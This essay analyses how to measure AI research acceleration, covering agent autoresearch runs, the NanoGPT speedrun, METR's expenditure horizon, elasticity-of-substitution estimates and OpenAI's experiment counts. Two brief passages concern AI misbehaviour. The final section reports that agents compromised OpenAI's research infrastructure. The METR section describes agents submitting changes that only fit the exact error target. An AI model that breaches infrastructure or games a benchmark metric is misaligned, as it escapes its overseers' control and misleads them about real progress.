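SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave the same task to an agent with 16 GPUs. SkyPilot's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* reports that the agent submitted about 910 runs in eight hours, of which about 700 gave valid results. The error fell from 1.003 to 0.974, or by 2.9%. Most of this came early:

| Runs | Main changes | Fall in error | Fall per 100 runs |
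|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | training settings | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 200–420 | width of the model | 0.004 | 0.0018 |
| 420–560 | settings for the wider model | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| 560–700 | optimiser | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 700–910 | combinations of settings | almost none | almost none |

The first 200 runs produced three quarters of the improvement, and the last 210 produced almost nothing. All the runs were the same size, so weighting them by compute would count them equally.

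Even the 2.9% may be slightly too high. Three of the 16 chips were H200s, which are faster than H100s and fit about 9% more training steps into five minutes. The same settings scored about 0.005 lower on the H200s. If the starting score came from an H100 and the final one from an H200, the change of chip would account for 0.005 of the 0.029 improvement. The remaining 2.4% would be about what Red Hat's agent achieved with one GPU and 198 runs.

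Having more GPUs changed how the agent searched. With one GPU, it tried one change at a time and waited for the result before choosing the next. With 16, it tested 10 to 13 variants at a time, including grids that combined several values of two settings. In one round, it tried six model widths, saw that wider models did better and chose the best width. It also began to screen ideas on the H100s and repeat the best two or three on the H200s. This caught some mistakes, such as a learning-rate setting that sometimes won on H100s but consistently lost on H200s.

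SkyPilot says that the agent reached its best score nine times faster than it would have with one GPU, in 8 hours instead of 72. But the 72-hour figure comes from a simulation. It is about the time 700 runs would take at ten an hour, so the simulation seems to assume that a single GPU would have needed all the same runs. An agent with one GPU could see each result before choosing the next run, so it might need fewer.

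Even on SkyPilot's figures, the faster search was less efficient. It used 128 GPU-hours where the single GPU would have used 72, because it did nine times as many runs per hour on sixteen times as many chips. A developer that gave its researchers agents and extra chips in the same quarter could report nine times as many experiments, even though each GPU-hour produced fewer of them.

The search cost about $270, including $9 for the agent's use of its language model. *Autoscaling autoresearch*, from Modal, another cloud company, describes an agent that used 238 GPU-hours for 113 experiments on a different training challenge. SkyPilot's agent ran eight times as many experiments with about half the compute.

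### The NanoGPT speedrun

A longer record of human work makes it easier to judge what agents contribute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The first version of the code, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. Anyone can submit a faster version, and each accepted version becomes the new record and the starting point for the next. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

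That success also made experiments smaller. A complete training run took 6 GPU-hours in 2024 and takes 0.19 now, so the weight of an experiment that tests an idea with one complete run has fallen by a factor of 31 at α = 1 and 5.6 at α = 0.5.

METR (2026) classified the 77 records by originality, with help from an AI coding tool. Relatively simple changes account for a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ones for about 1.5-fold. One simple change, moving the code to a newly released software library, saved 30% by itself. But one of the deeper changes, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2, so the time it saved in the speedrun understates its value to AI research.

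Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four to be deep, but they resembled recent human records. Four records are also too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

These four records show almost nothing about efficiency, because the teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work. An agent that set a record on its tenth attempt would look the same in the list as one that needed ten thousand.

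### What agents and people get for the same money

METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and compared their efficiency with people's in dollars. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The comparison needs a price for human progress. METR estimated this in two ways:

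- It interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that totalled 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%.
- It asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records from the interviews the model had guessed too low. METR therefore multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%.

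At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The correction factor comes from only six records, and METR's 95% interval for it is 1.07 to 2.62. That range alone would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900.

The true cost could be higher still, because METR left out work it could not assign to a record. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year, spread across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the six records' average of 24 hours. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes.

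It also ignored the contributors' compute, but this omission matters much less. The same contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for all 18 records, or about $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour per record at METR's rates. One of the two told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR gave six models access to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from record 78. For these agents, the proportions were reversed, with experiments making up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts and the models' own fees making up the rest. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to the GPUs and ran many experiments they probably did not need.

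Some of the apparent progress was noise. The agents could score their code as often as they liked, and training times and errors vary slightly between identical runs, so a lucky result could look like an improvement. METR therefore re-ran each apparently improved version at least 40 times. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The other four models had made real progress, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1% and about 1.5% respectively.

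The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth merging. He rejected changes that worked only because they fitted the exact error target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

The number of attempts was a poor guide to the quality of the ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of them combinations of a few settings. The maintainer's favourite change was a faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying the training step times in its logs.

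The horizon depends heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost per 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. At the lowest price, the two models' ranking reverses, though the difference there is small. METR argues that the measure is still useful for ranking models, which seems fair when the differences between them are large.

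The horizon also doesn't show how efficiently an agent uses experiments. Suppose an agent finds a 1.3% improvement and then gets stuck. People would need to spend about $3,300 to get the same improvement, so the agent's horizon is $3,300 whether it spent $500 or $3,000 to find it. This is why METR expects a less wasteful setup to make the agents cheaper without raising their horizons much. A developer that wants to know whether its agents waste compute should publish the whole curve of improvement against spending.

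### Newer models with equal budgets

METR did not test the models released in the following months, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, has tested several of them on another track of the speedrun. That track counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings.

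Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models, each with eight H200s and no internet access. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human submission needed 2,600. After 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours each, the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had saved 280 steps, five times as many as the 56 saved by GPT-5.5's best attempt. After almost nine days, Fable 5 had reduced the number of steps needed to 2,726.

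Giving every model the same number of experiments instead of the same number of hours barely changed their order, so the best models did not win just by running more experiments. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad result, even when a mistake in their own code had caused it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests with three random seeds, went back to rejected ideas when the recipe changed, and removed earlier changes that no longer helped. In 42 attempts, the agent discovered that the error varies slightly even when the same recipe is repeated on the same seed, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed can detect smaller differences without using more compute. Several models redesigned their tests to take advantage of this.

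This is good evidence that the value of a run depends on who chooses it and interprets the result. It is weaker evidence for ranking the models, because results varied a lot between attempts and Prime Intellect gave extra time to the most promising ones. None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method.

In an earlier trial, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. The best public recipe at the start needed 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. The agents reduced this to 2,930, and people had meanwhile reached 2,990.

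### Runs, GPU-hours and dollars for each improvement

The cases look very different depending on what is counted:

| Case | Runs | GPU-hours | Changes kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 198 | 20 | 29 | 2.3% lower error |
| SkyPilot | 910 | 128 | – | 2.9% lower error |
| Karpathy, two-day search | 700 | 384 (or 48) | 20 | 11% less training time |
| Prime Intellect, two agents | 10,000 | 14,000 | – | 9% fewer steps |
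| METR, GPT-5.5 | 650 versions | – | 4 of 5 mergeable | 1% less training time |
| METR, Opus 4.8 | – | – | 3 of 5 mergeable | 1.5% less training time |

Dividing the cost by the percentage gain gives the cost of each 1% gained. The dollar figures below assume $2 per GPU-hour for Red Hat, Karpathy and Prime Intellect, and exclude their agents' model fees. For METR, they assume each agent spent the full $10,000.

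| Case | Runs per 1% | GPU-hours per 1% | Dollars per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 86 | 9 | $17 |
| SkyPilot | 315 | 44 | $94 |
| Karpathy, two-day search | 64 | 35 (or 4) | $70 (or $9) |
| Prime Intellect, two agents | 1,100 | 1,500 | $3,100 |
| METR, GPT-5.5 | 650 | – | $10,000 |
| METR, Opus 4.8 | – | – | $6,700 |
| People on the speedrun, METR's estimate | – | – | $2,500 (labour only) |

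The first two rows show reductions in error, and lowering error by 1% takes far more than 1% more training time. In SkyPilot's search, 9% more training steps lowered the error by about 0.5%. At that rate, matching the agent's 2.9% reduction by training longer would take at least 50% more steps.

Karpathy's and METR's searches both measured training time. For each 1% reduction, GPT-5.5 needed about ten times as many attempts as Karpathy's agent and over 100 times as much money. The starting point probably explains most of this difference. Karpathy's recipe had been on its leaderboard for less than six weeks, while METR's agents started from code that people had been improving for almost two years. That code, Record 78, also included some changes made by earlier agents, and those agents had probably already found some of the easier improvements.

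Neither a raw count of experiments nor a compute-weighted one accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. If a developer's researchers have used up the easy ones, they may need to run ten times as many experiments just to progress at the old rate.

The dollar comparison may not apply far beyond the speedrun. METR chose the task partly because results are cheap to check. A training run takes less than two minutes, so even 40 repeats cost little. At the frontier, checking whether a new training method works can cost millions of dollars, so the agents' habit of testing many small variations would be much harder to afford. The speedrun also has one clear number to improve, which many research questions lack.

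The agents may also have had an unfair advantage. METR discarded earlier attempts that started from record 12 because the models had memorized later records. It found no sign that they had memorized any records after 78, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun.

METR's comparison also provides little evidence about researchers who use AI tools, though most developers' claims of faster research are about them. A person could let an agent do the tuning and step in when it gets stuck, and the two together might achieve more for the money than either alone. METR cautions that this is not guaranteed, because an earlier trial found that people sometimes did worse with AI help than without it. Measuring the combined effect would require an experiment in which some researchers have AI assistance and others don't.

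## Estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence on how well labour can replace compute comes from what developers buy. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages and a developer responds by giving each researcher far more of it, compute can probably do some of the researchers' work. Economists' estimates on this basis lead to opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment.

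Suppose AI tools give a developer ten times as much research labour but no new chips. If useful experiments can be any size, researchers can design smaller ones and run more of them, so the extra labour makes up for some of the missing compute. But if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the developer's biggest training run, the developer has enough chips for only a few, and much of the extra labour goes unused.

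### The constant-elasticity production function

Economists usually describe this trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

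When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort no matter how much labour the developer adds. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. The table holds compute fixed, sets γ to 0.5 and starts with K and L both equal to 1:

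| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to learn whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could make progress keep accelerating without new chips. In their model, this is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it happens only if better algorithms make further improvements so much easier that even a fixed team of people would make progress faster and faster. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

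For each company and year, they compared the logarithm of compute per employee with the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute. By definition, σ is the slope of the line through these points. They allowed each company its own starting level so that permanent differences between companies, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, would not affect the slope.

The data are rough. Headcounts include operations and product staff. Wages come from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices are cloud rental rates per FLOP for the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

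The first version of the estimate uses research compute as the input. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. This number is the frontier-equivalent count multiplied by a constant for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. In practice, the second version adds training compute to the regression.

When the model's inputs are labour and research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58 (95% range about 1.3 to 3.9), which makes them strong substitutes. When near-frontier experiments replace research compute as the input, the estimate is −0.10 (about −0.9 to 0.7). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Both ranges use the larger of the paper's two standard errors for each estimate.

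An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, training runs and research compute both grow a hundredfold, and headcount doubles. Compute per researcher then rises 50-fold while its relative price falls tenfold, so σ is log 50 ÷ log 10, or 1.7.

If we count near-frontier experiments instead, each one takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it has become ten times more expensive relative to wages. The number of experiments hasn't changed, but twice as many researchers share them, so experiments per researcher have halved. The developer's behaviour is the same as in the previous calculation, but σ is now log 0.5 ÷ log 0.1, or about 0.3.

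Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

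The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every case. That holds for the second column, but the first is less stable than the paper suggests. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89).

The second column has a more serious problem. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by construction. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression fits 98% of the variation. With training compute held constant, only headcount can vary on the left-hand side. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

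They also argue for the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate greatly. However, training compute is already built into the left-hand side, so it would absorb much of the variation anyway, which makes this test weaker than it would be with real data on research compute. A developer could settle the question fairly easily by publishing its research compute and largest training run for each of the past ten years.

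### Davidson's case that compute limits research less

Others have used an elasticity of substitution estimated elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing to illustrate how strongly a lack of compute might hold back research. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

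Davidson starts from estimates of the substitution parameter ρ in the wider economy, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If compute and labour start with equal weight, these values imply that progress with unlimited labour could be at most 2 to 100 times as fast as today. The manufacturing estimate gives a limit of about 6. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible, because unlimited labour of the highest quality could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise all the code and look for ideas that need little compute. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such options. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the elasticity of substitution σ between 0.83 and 1.

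He also thinks the economic estimates are a poor guide for other reasons:

- They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI might multiply research labour by thousands.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
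- Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker limits, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast AI workers might reorganise in days.

His most important argument for counting experiments is that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. The obvious objection is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, which advances as algorithms improve.

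Davidson gives two answers to the objection that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about any one developer, because the leading companies' share of the world's compute may have grown. It also doesn't show how much of the shortfall in experiments was made up by better extrapolation and how much by adding researchers.

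The first reader to reply to Davidson objected to the CES calculation for a different reason. The function treats labour and compute alike, so if unlimited labour could speed up research only sixfold, the same would be true of unlimited compute. By this reasoning, a company that had only an abacus could have concluded that modern chips would make its research only a few times faster. The limit depends on assuming that labour and compute are in balance today, and the reader saw no reason to assume this. Compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by only three or four.

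The reply adds that if labour and compute were strong complements, companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate rests on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. If the real input is near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive, complementarity would lead companies to spend heavily on compute.

Much of this dispute matters little for speed-ups of the size developers now claim. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the effort at the low end of Davidson's range and 3.2 times at the high end. The two results differ much only when labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But at a σ of zero, ten times the labour adds nothing, so it still matters a great deal whether research depends on near-frontier experiments.

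### Using cost shares

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating σ. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort, and assumes that developers minimise costs. Under that assumption, a 1% increase in any input raises effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. If experimental compute made up 60% of the research budget, 10% more of it would raise effort by about 6%.

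Research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending on each. Like a count with α = 1, this average treats a dollar spent on many small runs as equal to a dollar spent on one large run, and both assume that developers allocate their spending well. The average is accurate only for small changes. If compute and labour are complements and labour grows much faster, the effect of adding more labour shrinks at a rate that can't be worked out from today's cost shares.

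*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9% and rising. The figure could fall again if experimental compute becomes a bottleneck. The paper cites Whitfill and Wu for this possibility but leaves it out of its model.

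The September paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier results inconclusive and says it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. It suggests that developers give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative it suggests is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

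The three answers would show whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. In a CES function, the answers for researchers and for compute multiply to the answer for both when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Their product is smaller than the answer for both when σ is below 1 (complements) and larger when σ is above 1 (substitutes). For example, a manager might answer 1.2 for researchers, 1.3 for compute and 1.8 for both. Since 1.2 × 1.3 is 1.56, which is less than 1.8, that manager believes labour and compute are complements.

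### From eight times the code to eight times the experiments

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to infer how much more each researcher achieves as a result. Kwa works at METR but presents the argument as his own opinion and says colleagues disagree. In its paper on the expenditure horizon, METR says code output is difficult to map to research productivity.

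His model uses the same kind of function, but here σ describes how well code can replace a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing. Suppose a researcher spent half her time on code before AI made her g times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else. In the Cobb–Douglas case, her best division of time stays the same, so if she produces eight times as much code, g is 8. Her total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

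If σ isn't 1, she also changes how she divides her time. With β as the share of time she used to spend on code, U as the rise in her total output and M as the rise in her code output, the model gives

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g × (g ÷ U)^(σ−1)

The second equation multiplies her coding speed by the change in her coding time. We know M is 8, so we can solve for g and U at each σ:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent on code | Total uplift (U) |
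|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the speed-up and the value of extra code offset each other. If extra code were of little use without other work, researchers would have moved away from coding, and they would have needed an enormous speed-up to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e² (about 7.39), the value at which a small change in σ has no effect on the result.

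Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. The uplift could be even lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, a central estimate that Kwa calls sketchy, gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. Kwa's central guess for the uplift is about 2.5.

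Suppose a developer reported eight times as many experiments instead. If researchers used to spend half their time setting up and monitoring experiments, the same calculation would give an uplift of 2.83. But experiments use a lot of compute and merging code uses almost none. With the same chips, eight times as many runs must on average be an eighth of the size. If they all shrink equally, the compute-weighted count rises by a factor of 8^(1−α):

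| α | Rise in the weighted count | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The uplift is above 2 only if α is below one third. Dataset comparisons on benchmarks that suit small models would meet that condition, but questions about stability at full size would not.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which applies to experiments only if each one still takes some of their time. Runs that an agent launches overnight take almost none, so a researcher has little reason to skip one that is barely worth doing. The same problem affects Kwa's argument that code and other work can't be perfect complements. Kwa argues that if they were, code output could at most double, but a commenter on the post points out that this limit assumes nobody writes code that contributes nothing. That assumption is very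 doubtful for experiments started by agents.

The cancellation doesn't carry over well either, because at α = 0.5 the weighted count rises 2.8-fold, far from e². The uplift rises from 1.55 to 1.83 as σ falls from 2 to 0.5. This range is fairly narrow, so the choice of α matters more. Other assumptions have close equivalents. Longer code for the same purpose corresponds to splitting one run into several, and a change in who counts as an active contributor corresponds to a change in who counts as an active experimenter.

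An uplift per researcher speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that overall speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this estimate, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast if compute stays fixed, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

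The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar relationship for labour and compute, according to Kwa. In its model, coding labour and experiment compute together produce experiment throughput, and research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, then multiplies it. If agents doubled coding labour and the chips stayed the same, throughput would be 1.46 times as high under Greenblatt's exponents, even if the number of logged runs doubled.

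### What researchers expect and what they would trade

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and that most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

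With equal weights on labour and compute, a 900-fold increase in labour that speeds up progress 2 to 20 times corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 to 0.93. So these researchers regarded labour and compute as complements, though the upper end of their range is close to Davidson's view. The conversion is rough because compute kept growing at its usual rate in the scenario. The sample was very small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews predate today's coding agents.

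Researchers disagreed about whether many small experiments could replace large ones. Coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But one researcher warned that small experiments would be of limited value if their results didn't carry over to larger models. For example, training with human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The same researcher suggested running each experiment at the smallest size that is still informative, which would partly avoid this problem.

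Interviewees also disagreed about how much better experiments could be. One thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value and that abundant AI labour might find more of them. If the second interviewee is right, counting runs would miss most of the gain, however the runs are weighted.

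In November 2026 OpenAI published a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The Russian technology site iXBT reports 101 respondents in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

If we take the answers literally, they imply that agents speed up the team's research. Suppose agents multiply each person's work by u. A team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, so 0.6 × u = 1, which gives u = 1.67. That is well below Kwa's central guess of 2.5 for Anthropic. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the compute answer then implies an exponent of 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. With all its people and chips, the team would be 1.67^0.41, or 1.23, times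 as fast with agents as without them. This result depends very little on σ. It is 1.26 if σ is 0.5 and 1.21 if labour and compute are perfect substitutes.

Taken literally, the answers probably overstate u. A team that had to lose 40% of its people would probably choose those it could most easily spare, and the smaller team would spend less time on coordination, so it would lose less than 40% of its output. Asking about hours instead of people would avoid both problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* offers one such reading of the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, in which the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with technical staff who each did four hours' work in every hour.

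The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In METR's (2026) survey on how much AI raised the value of people's work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise. Researchers who have built their work around agents might give up a lot to avoid losing them mid-project, even if they could have managed nearly as well without ever adopting them.

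OpenAI's question measures the value of agents in units of compute, but not the relative value of experiments of different sizes. A team that gave up 30% of its compute might cancel one large run or several thousand small ones. Asking respondents which runs they would cancel first would give direct evidence about the weight exponent, because their answers would show how much compute they would use for one large result instead of many small ones.

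## What AI developers have reported about their own experiments

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own logs, but they have published very little of that data. The clearest public claim about the number of experiments is in OpenAI's post of 6 September 2026. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and that August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

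### What OpenAI's count leaves out

The growth in compute matters because the reported figure depends on two others:

experiments per experimenter = compute per experimenter ÷ average compute per experiment

If compute per experimenter doubled and experiments per experimenter tripled, the average experiment shrank by a third. If both doubled, the average size stayed the same, and the extra compute might explain the whole rise in experiments. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute per experimenter had grown, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

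The post's methods appendix defines "researcher" but not "experiment", so a sweep of 500 runs could count as 1 experiment or 500. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the runs were or whether failed ones count.

Counting only "active" experimenters may matter just as much. Suppose 100 researchers each run 10 experiments a month, or 1,000 in total. Later, 40 stop running experiments to review agents' work, and the other 60 run 15 each. Experiments per active experimenter have risen by 50%, but the total has fallen to 900. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's record as experiments "per researcher", which in this example would have fallen from 10 to 9.

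The two groups could differ a lot at OpenAI, because the company counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly people use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If experiments are spread as unevenly, a few people whose agents start thousands of runs could raise the average to a record while the typical researcher's count hardly changes. Publishing the median as well would show whether this had happened.

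Other evidence in the post makes it likely that agents contributed something to the rise. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The uses that grew notably included technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours to help people fix their experiments. A researcher who can repair a broken job in minutes will probably run more experiments on the same chips.

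However, humans intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the new bottleneck.

### How the August restrictions changed the mix of work

August was also an unusual month for OpenAI's experiments. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

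Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the rise offset about 85% of the fall. Those three figures are enough to work out Astra's earlier share of the allocation, a:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a = 0.255, so Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total:

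| Share of the original GPU allocation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% |

The total fell by about 2%. The calculation is inexact because OpenAI's 85% is rounded, but with an offset of 80% or 90%, Astra's share would still be between 24% and 27%, and the total would have fallen by 1.4% to 3.2%.

A count weighted by total compute would therefore barely register the episode, although researchers had lost more than half of their GPUs for the company's most advanced model. The effect on other weightings depends on how many runs each class had, and OpenAI gives no run counts for the episode. Suppose an Astra-class run took ten times as many GPU-hours as a run on another model, and that the size of runs within each class didn't change:

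| α | Change in the weighted count |
|---|---|
| 0 | +15% |
| 0.5 | +10% |
| 0.8 | +4% |
| 1 | −2% |

The same chips can do more small runs than large ones, so restricting Astra would have raised the raw count. This could have contributed to the record in August, but it can't explain much of a large rise, because under these assumptions the raw count could rise by at most 17.2%, the increase in GPUs for other models. OpenAI's experiment count may also cover many jobs besides the reinforcement learning workloads in this analysis.

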